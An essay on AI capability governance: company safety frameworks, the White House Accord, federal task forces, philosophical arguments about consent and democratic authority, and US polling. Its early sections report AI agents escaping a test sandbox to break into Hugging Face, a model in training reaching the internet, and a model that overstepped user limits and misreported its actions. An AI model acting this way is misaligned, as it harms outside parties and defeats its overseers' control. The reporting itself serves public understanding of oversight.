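# Who should decide which AI capabilities are developed, and how governments can restrict them

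## Who decides now which AI capabilities are developed?

A capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is something the system can do, such as translating a contract, writing a program or finding a security flaw in a web browser, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Controlling AI capabilities raises questions of policy and political theory about who has the right to decide what the most powerful systems will be able to do, and how a public body can enforce its decision. The options under discussion include bans and pauses, licences for developers, limits on computing power, restrictions on research and rules about who gets access. Supporters of public control hold that some capabilities are too dangerous for private companies to create on their own judgement. Their opponents would leave capabilities unrestricted and regulate only how people use them.

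As of early December 2026, the companies that build AI models decide which capabilities to develop. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are headquartered, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary government review of new models before release. Otherwise, the authorities have mostly acted once a model exists, as with an order the same month on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some states require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These requirements let outsiders see more of what a company is doing but give them no say in what it builds.

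### Capability and use

A law on use forbids or punishes what a person does, such as breaking into a computer, with or without the help of AI. A rule on capabilities applies to the developer, possibly before the model has any users. The two are hard to separate in practice because one capability serves many purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's security staff repair them or help a criminal gang break in.

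A model may also be able to do things that it won't do for a particular user, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking in a set of tests with "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra still has the hacking skills, and OpenAI planned to open the advanced ones to a small group of testers, and later to more people doing defensive work, while withholding them from the general public. So a company can restrict a use very tightly and still have created the capability, which then exists for anyone who steals the model or gets past its restrictions.

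### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. To develop one, a company's staff first test designs and training data on small models and decide what the large one should be good at. In the main training run, a computer program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Much of the training after that is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Staff then use the model for internal code and experiments before the company releases it to everybody or to chosen customers.

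OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It emphasises sandboxes (computing environments sealed off from the outside) during research, and testing and monitoring the model's behaviour during internal deployment. For external deployment, it also emphasises preventing misuse.

Someone can say no at any of these points, but the effect depends on when they do. A company that declines to start a training run prevents the capability from being created. One that declines to release a finished model only keeps the capability from outsiders, while its own staff, and anyone who breaks in, may still have it. But the earlier decision has to be made with less information. Before training, nobody can say with confidence what the model will be able to do, while by the time of release there are test results to argue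 about. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained on 7 August that a few days of testing Astra, which had already been built, had led it to conclude that it could not rule out that the model posed its highest level of danger in hacking.

One reason for the surprise is that a general training run produces many abilities together. The training text covers chemistry, tax law, chess and the source code of browsers, and the procedure rewards better prediction of all of it. To predict a programmer's next line well, a model has to track what the program does, which also helps it find where the program breaks. There is no separate run for finding security flaws that a developer could skip. OpenAI reported Astra's gains in programming and in hacking from the same round of tests.

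Later training aimed at particular behaviour can have side effects too. OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. It had also become worse at staying within the limits users set, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline, which suggests that nobody there had intended it or could yet explain it.

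Still, developers do choose to develop some abilities. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, with a subtitle about advancing the frontier of "aligned cybersecurity agents". OpenAI decided to sell this model, named for cybersecurity, two months after it had called hacking ability a critical risk in a general model. That decision may well be sensible if defenders benefit most.

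### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step with software tools) had to turn security flaws into working attacks. The agents got out of the test environment, compromised accounts elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. No customer had asked for any of this, and a check at release would not have prevented it, because the damage came from a company testing its own systems.

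OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Replaying a known incident is an easy test for a monitor built with that incident in mind, but the result does show that there had been time to intervene.

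### Safety frameworks and the companies' own halts

Each company writes its own safety framework, which is the nearest thing to a rulebook for these decisions. The framework names the dangerous abilities the company will test for and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, seek approval or stop. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and described its purpose as "planning what our company would do as those capabilities emerge".

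Under that framework a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human help, it can build working "zero-day exploits", from minor to severe, against many critical systems that are in actual use and well defended. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack against hardened targets from start to finish.

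On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In trials led by outside or in-house experts, it also chained together flaws in a hardened browser so that a web page could run commands on the computer running the browser.

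The same document contains OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. The release came 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI had defined the threshold, measured the model against it, decided which protections were enough and concluded that it had put them in place.

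The framework had some effect, and OpenAI did more than a company concerned only with speed would have done. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

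On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, for which it had already set a release month. In some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) involves "a trade-off". OpenAI made that trade-off itself. It stopped the release, but work on the underlying model is set to continue.

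A company can also change its own safety rules. During the August halt, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The planned changes were towards more safeguards, covering training as well as release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy on one central point. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and no outside body had to agree to the revision. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But that argument applies whenever the race is close, which is when a promise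 to pause would matter most.

OpenAI accepts in principle that this arrangement should not last. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law published in June, states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". But under its detailed recommendations, developers would "remain responsible for deployment decisions". A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could not approve or block them. If the centre did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's reason is that the centre still needs staff, money and expertise. That is a fair point about the centre today, but even with those resources it would only advise under this plan, and the company would still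 decide.

### The White House Accord

The federal government's main answer to the events of the summer was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The text fills a single page, plus signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

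1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemical threats, and that keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees to repairs.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

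The first layer covers training, where the Hugging Face attack showed it was needed. But all four layers concern whether a company's controls work. None names an ability that a company must not create, or a level at which it must stop. Each company also has wide latitude in how it meets them, since, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

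The Accord is not legally binding because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. The companies signed voluntarily, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, even when their motive is safety. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, after several of the companies' leaders called for a slower pace.

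### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

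The Force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot itself fine a company or forbid a training run. Some of its members, especially Ferguson, have legal powers in their other posts, and Crowell & Moring list the FTC and the SEC among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI. The Force's own work is study and persuasion. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

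Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

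Clayton has said that the group will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* (El Cronista) reports that he pointed to finance as a precedent, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body writes rules for its members and disciplines those who break them. American stockbrokers have one, but the SEC supervises it under a statute, and the AI companies would have no equivalent supervisor unless Congress created one.

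On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories, with SpaceX, now the parent of xAI, attending in xAI's place. The meeting set deadlines for the Accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to have" a committee of its own board meet and review its compliance, according to the White House text quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will now be able to tell whether a company has met a deadline, which they could not do under the September text, but the content of the standards is still undecided.

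### Investors, customers and the armed forces

Investors can influence what companies develop, because companies need capital and the people who supply it expect a return. The Reuters report on the December meeting, *Des responsables de l'administration américaine ont rencontré jeudi les signataires*, printed a stock-market code beside every company except OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic and SpaceX, like the older firms, now have public shareholders. Ordinary shareholders elect directors, and the independent committees under the Accord consist of directors. Each of the halts described above delayed work that investors had paid for. This may have affected particular decisions, but it is hard to document how much. Investors can also push towards caution. In 2025, an advisory committee recommended that the SEC make listed companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI.

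Customers have a steadier influence on which capabilities are developed. OpenAI had intended GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, where it would handle harder tasks with less human help. People who pay for an agent want it to finish the job, and persistence is close to the trait that went wrong. They also dislike interruptions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the safeguards to make this less frequent.

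The federal government is also a customer, and it can set conditions on its purchases that it has not imposed by law. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that a July 2025 executive order requires language models sold to federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which means developers have to change those models' guardrails. OpenAI's June proposal would use purchasing conditions for safety, by barring agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised evaluation.

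Military buyers can reward a developer or shut it out, but the rest of the government doesn't have to follow. According to a November 2026 Business Today headline, Anthropic was expanding its business with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, despite a Pentagon blacklist. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, will also build the system for receiving incident reports from AI companies, including Anthropic.

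## What would give anyone the right to decide?

OpenAI had the power to release GPT-6 Astra because it owned the model and no law prevented the release. Legitimacy is what gives a decision-maker the right to decide for other people, and it is possible to have power without it. A burglar with a copied key can open a tenant's door but has no right to decide who comes in. Legitimacy also differs from good judgement. Even if OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and an elected legislature would have decided wrongly, that would not settle which of them had the right to decide.

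A company that develops a model usually claims the liberty to do its own work without interference, while a government that forbids the model claims the authority to make rules that others have to obey. Most people accept that a liberty ends where it seriously endangers somebody else, so the company's claim depends largely on whether developing the capability does that.

An invented case, with a simpler forecast than any real one, makes the arguments easier to compare. In it, a company is ready to train a model that should speed up medical research. Everyone agrees that if all goes well, new treatments will save 20 million lives over ten years, but that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people.

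The expected number of deaths is 1% of a billion, or 10 million, and the expected number of lives saved is 99% of 20 million, or 19.8 million. On a simple count of lives, the company should go ahead. But the count leaves out who benefits and who bears the risk. In a world of 8 billion people the catastrophe would kill one person in eight, so the project gives each person an extra 1 in 800 chance of dying. A cancer patient might gladly accept that, while a healthy 20-year-old might not.

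### Consent

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people unless those people, or someone entitled to act for them, have authorised it.
2. Developing frontier models imposes a grave risk on people outside the company.
3. A company's own decision does not authorise that risk.
4. Therefore companies may not decide alone to develop frontier models.

Even some critics of "democratic AI" accept part of this. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley mostly criticizes how people use the word "democratic" in AI debates, but he also worries about "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for".

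One objection is that ordinary life is full of risks that nobody agreed to. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a chemical works endangers the town around it. In most countries, though, drivers need licences, chemical works need permits, and the people they injure can sue. Legislatures made those rules, so somebody with a claim to represent the pedestrian has authorised the risk. The possible damage is also limited, and falls far short of a billion deaths, for which no company could compensate the families.

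Nobody could obtain everyone's consent either. If each of 8 billion people had a veto, a single refusal would stop the medical model, and the same rule would have stopped most power stations. The patients who would then die have not consented to that. A defender of the veto can answer that withholding a cure is less serious than imposing a danger, and many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. But 20 million lives are a lot to set aside for that reason. Requiring consent is only plausible if a representative can give it on everyone's behalf, which leaves open who that representative is.

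The argument from consent depends heavily on the size of the risk, a factual question on which people disagree. If the chance of catastrophe in the medical case were one in a billion instead of 1%, the expected number of deaths would be one, and the objection would be no stronger than an objection to a new ferry. The Hugging Face attack showed that a company's internal test can harm outsiders, but it fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical, so it cannot easily dismiss the danger. A company with billions of dollars at stake should not be the only one estimating the risk.

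There is a stronger case that a company cannot authorise the risk by its own decision. Customers who accept terms of service and investors who buy shares can consent only for themselves. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Masley notes that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, but using a chatbot doesn't mean accepting the dangers of the next one.

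A better reply is that legislatures know what the companies are doing and have left it lawful, which might count as permission. This has some force in the United States, because the White House Accord puts no limit on capabilities. But a legislature may be silent because it has never taken up the question or its members cannot agree.

If the argument succeeds, it shows only that companies have no right to decide alone. Development does not have to stop, and someone still has to be given the decision.

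### Freedom of enterprise and inquiry

Those who would leave the choice with developers start from the opposite presumption:

1. People may pursue research and business as they see fit unless someone can show a sufficient reason to stop them.
2. Research advances best when researchers choose their own problems, because nobody can predict where it will lead.
3. Developing AI capabilities is research and business of this kind.
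4. Therefore developers, and not a public authority, should choose which capabilities to develop.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote a classic defence of leaving the choice to researchers, *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away, few fit together and the work stalls. If they work in sight of one another, each can respond to the latest piece someone has placed, and the picture grows quickly without a plan. A director who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person could see. Scientists can respond to one another's work in the same way because they publish their results.

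Polanyi drew some of his evidence from his own experience. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on the BBC's *Brains Trust* and could not think of a technical use for the theory of relativity, which was by then forty years old. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. That summer, a British funding committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could balance their research. Polanyi helped draw up the chemistry list but found it vague and trivial, and he thought the exercise had almost no effect on the universities.

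If Polanyi was right, no public body can reliably order in advance a model that has medical skill but no skill at hacking. He did think research could be stopped, and gave the example of the Soviet Union, which halted genetics for twenty-five years. He wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." On this view, a government could forbid the medical model but could not plan a harmless version of it. That is probably too strong for AI, since developers do shape their models to some extent, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

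The relativity story also weakens Polanyi's argument, because he and Russell failed to foresee a weapon. The unpredictability of research is a poor reason for confidence when one of the possible surprises is a catastrophe. Polanyi's account also doesn't fit an AI company very well. He expressly excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories. The scientists he had in mind published their findings, and their peers could refuse to print bad work or appoint bad researchers. A company that keeps its methods secret has no such peers to restrain it, and its rivals cannot build on what it learns.

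The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher denies that free inquiry always comes first. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he imagines research revealing that a certain mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish, when cooked, explodes with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Even people who regard science as morally neutral might agree that researchers should not pursue this, but they would add that the case is extreme, because nobody can foresee the consequences of most research. The medical model is less extreme than the recipe because its likely effects are good, but its worst effect is also known in advance.

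Kitcher's main example is research into whether women or racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain roles. He supposes that the evidence will probably be inconclusive, that the public will take it as proof of inferiority anyway, and that this belief will make life worse for already disadvantaged people. On these assumptions, he argues, researchers should not do the work, because those people can expect only harm from it. He concludes that there is no right to free inquiry where it would unfairly add to the burdens of the badly off. By the same reasoning, it matters who would get the new treatments in the medical case. If they reached only rich countries while the catastrophe could strike anywhere, the poor would bear a risk for other people's benefit.

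Kitcher nevertheless calls a ban on such research a "further, illegitimate, step". He expects that people would suspect officials of hiding an unpleasant truth, and that prejudice would grow. This reason does not apply to dangerous AI capabilities, because the damage a thief could do with a stolen hacking model does not depend on what the public believes about it. A ban on such models might fail for other reasons, but it would not make the harm worse in the way he describes.

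Kitcher proposes "well-ordered science" as a standard for choosing research. Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote his 2011 definition, under which science is well ordered when its choice of problems "would be endorsed by an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view". Scientists tell the participants which projects are feasible and what might follow from them, and the participants take account of one another's needs. Richardson explains in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society* that Kitcher rejects both a science that answers only to its own standards and "vulgar democracy", unconstrained majority rule by citizens who have not been taught about the subject.

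Kitcher wants institutions that reach roughly the results this conversation would have reached. He thinks actually holding it on a national scale would be a very bad idea. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what those results are. Kitcher's imagined participants represent every perspective in the world and have to draw up a whole research agenda. The philosopher John Rawls gave his imaginary deliberators the much easier task of picking principles of justice from a short list without knowing their own place in society, and philosophers still argue about whether he worked out their answer correctly.

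The decision about the medical model is easier because it is only a yes or a no. But the cancer patient and the healthy 20-year-old would both take part, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out what they would agree on after a perfect discussion. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to adopt this ideal and that the traditional arguments for democracy do not support it.

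Perhaps people can improve how these decisions are made without knowing the ideal. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can recognise a reduction in discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, letting patients, outside scientists and the people at risk all influence the decision on the medical model would be better than leaving it to the company, whatever the ideal conversation would have concluded.

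The presumption of liberty still matters because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. For most capabilities, such as better translation, nobody could meet that burden. The medical model is different, partly because a liberty belongs to everyone. If freedom of research allows one company to take a 1% risk of catastrophe, it allows nine others to do the same. Ten independent risks of 1% give a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe.

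### Democratic authority

In a democracy, the usual way to authorise a risk on everyone's behalf is through elected representatives. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Their argument comes to this:

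1. In a democracy the people are sovereign, and should decide together, as equals, on choices that will profoundly change all their lives.
2. Building AGI would change all their lives in this way.
3. AGI is not inevitable, so building it is a choice.
4. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice.
5. Therefore the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, who advised President Biden on domestic policy, think guardrails are necessary but that the public should first decide whether to build AGI at all. They wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model and the public debate was mostly about guardrails. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. The example is fair, but human cloning never promised profits like AI's, so refusing AGI would probably be much harder.

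Lazar and Pascal argue that even if the public said yes, companies would still need democratic control. They say "democratic inputs" are not enough, because whoever invites the inputs also decides what they may be about. Interviews with people who work on AI give this some support. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) reports that commercial developers tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, and seldom on which problems to work on. Lazar and Pascal therefore want a publicly funded AI programme alongside the private ones. They also fear that even a safe AGI could end self-government. If it were better than humans at making and enforcing rules, people would be strongly tempted to let it set society's priorities as well.

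Their most doubtful premise is that people should decide together on anything that will profoundly change all their lives. The car and the contraceptive pill did that, but few people would say that a majority should have been able to forbid the pill because it disapproved of how others would live. Masley gives the example of a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If the town votes on everything built there, the Muslims will probably never get their mosque. He sees the same impulse in campaigners against data centres who claim that nobody wants AI, when many people do. He would also leave the values of chatbots to their makers, since models that reflected the average voter's views would give uncertain answers about evolution.

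But Masley does not extend this to grave dangers. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and that AI may justify interventions he would not normally consider. This leaves him closer to Lazar and Pascal than his examples suggest. A majority that found machine-made medicine distasteful would have no right to stop the medical model for that reason, but it would have a much better claim to stop it because of the 1%.

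A vote on AGI would also need a question that people could answer. Companies build new models on top of old ones and general abilities arrive gradually, so there may be no single training run that produces AGI. A legislature could more easily vote on the medical model, because the project and its expected effects are specific. Polls and citizens' panels could inform legislators, but the legislators would still have to vote.

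In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against democratizing AI in the sense of involving more people in more decisions about it, from design to deployment. He thinks the demand has weak foundations, because it does not respond to a real need for legitimation, and that it duplicates existing forms of governance. He also objects that participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. That seems right, since people with several jobs or small children have little time for meetings. He also thinks broad participation is morally short-sighted and would create new problems.

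The charge of duplication is reasonable for a program that sorts job applications, because discrimination law already covers hiring. It is weak for frontier capabilities in the United States, where no public body decides which ones a company may create. His paper argues against mass participation, and someone could accept all of it and still want an elected legislature to control the medical model. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratizing AI that they consider plausible at first glance but misconceived. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means and whether it is desirable.

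Any majority decision needs protection for those who lose. Cohen and Suzor emphasise contestability, the ability of outsiders to challenge a decision that does not serve the public interest. This requires freedom to organise, divided power and independent sources of information. They apply this to AI companies, but people would need the same protections against a government that kept dangerous capabilities for itself. People can challenge most products after release, but they would have to challenge the medical model before training, since no court can reverse a catastrophe.

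### Expertise

Many people would prefer to leave a technical question to those who understand it:

1. The people who best understand a risk should decide whether to take it.
2. AI researchers best understand the risks of frontier models.
3. Therefore AI researchers should decide.

Researchers at the leading companies know things that nobody else does, because they have the unreleased models and the test results. But their knowledge has limits, as OpenAI's surprise at the decline of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Judging the medical case also requires people who understand hospitals and drug trials. Polanyi observed that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, and that scientific opinion is reliable because specialists in neighbouring fields check one another. Outside specialists can check the work of a company's researchers only if the company gives them access to the model. Researchers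 who hold shares in their employer also have a reason to see the risk as small.

Even perfect knowledge of the risks would not give researchers the right to decide which ones other people must accept. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient chooses whether to have it. Suppose researchers find that a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, saving 5 million lives in expectation. If the delay also held back new treatments by a year, about 2 million patients would die waiting for them. The researchers can estimate both numbers, but their training does not equip them to judge whether 2 million patients should die so that everyone else is safer.

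The decision still depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. On a simple count of lives, the medical model is worth building only if that chance is below about 2%. Two experts who agreed about everything else would give opposite advice if one put the chance at 0.1% and the other at 5%. If the public ignored expert estimates, it would be guessing whether the risk was low enough.

In Larroulet Philippi's account of well-ordered science, scientists say which projects are plausible and what they would probably lead to, and the other participants bring their knowledge of people's needs and values. A legislature can divide the work similarly by setting the level of risk it will accept and leaving an expert agency to judge whether a particular model meets it. The agency's experts then have real authority, but it comes from elected representatives, who can take it back.

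### The boundary problem

Saying that "the people" should decide leaves open which people. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

One answer is to include everybody whose interests the decision affects. For the medical model that means the whole world, since foreigners could die in the catastrophe and foreign patients could benefit from the treatments. Another answer is to include only those whom the decision coerces. An American law on AI development would bind companies in the United States, so on this view Americans could reasonably decide alone. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 960 million of the billion would be people in other countries, who had no vote. Himmelreich notes that companies can easily transfer and sell AI across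 the globe, so that the society living under it is global.

Future people are a harder case because they cannot vote, sue or protest. They would gain from better medicine, but if the gamble went wrong, they could inherit a ruined world or never exist. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, and Polanyi thought Britain had followed this idea in practice, whatever its leading theorists said. Kitcher's ideal conversation includes people not yet born and is not limited to one country. Real institutions can only appoint somebody to speak for future people or put certain decisions beyond the reach of a simple majority. Neither is consent, because future people cannot dismiss a guardian who serves them badly.

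A national legislature has a stronger claim to decide than a company does, because it answers to some of the people at risk. It leaves out foreigners and future people, but a company's board of directors leaves them out too, along with nearly everybody else.

The boundary problem makes it easier to justify forbidding a capability than allowing it. If Congress forbade the medical model, it would be using its ordinary authority over companies in its territory. Foreign patients would lose a benefit they had hoped for, and anyone who counts a life not saved as equal to a life taken will think this wrongs them too. If Congress allowed the model, it would be accepting a 1 in 800 chance of death on behalf of billions of people who never elected it. American voters can accept that risk for themselves, but it is much less clear that they can accept it for everyone else.

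## What does the public want, and how could it be given a say?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but very few want it to stop. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% considered it too fast, 8% considered it too slow, and roughly a quarter thought it was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

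People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it slowed down. Reuters and Ipsos asked about slowing it down in an online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and roughly a third were unsure or did not answer. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in the same week. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought the country needed AI to compete.

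Regulation also has wide support. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults, and two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. But half of those polled said AI was good for them personally, so a law that took away tools they use might lose support quickly.

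All these questions were about AI in general, which includes homework helpers as well as models that can break into a browser. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. But wanting AI slowed down to protect truck drivers' jobs is not the same as wanting a limit on hacking ability. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, makes strong public support a condition for lifting the ban it proposes, and polls like these could not show whether the public supported lifting it.

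### How the question changes the answer

Reuters and Ipsos also asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. Yet most people in the CBS News/YouGov survey thought the country must develop AI faster than China. A supporter of a pause could accurately quote the first result, and an opponent the second. Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between two goals, while people in the CBS survey could favour both beating China and slowing down, and many evidently did.

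Even within the Reuters/Ipsos poll, "safe and responsible" development had 18 points more support than slowing down. Hardly anyone is against responsibility, and the phrase doesn't mention any tradeoff. "Slowing down" does suggest one, and far more people had no opinion about it. These comparisons give only a rough idea of the effect of wording, because the questions also differ in substance. To measure it properly, a pollster would randomly split one sample in half and ask each half a different version of the same question.

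It is harder to tell how much people care about AI compared with other issues. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. That is a lot for a new issue, but voters can call several issues "major", and the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity bills. The result does not show where AI would rank if voters listed their own concerns.

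### The 2026 votes on data centres

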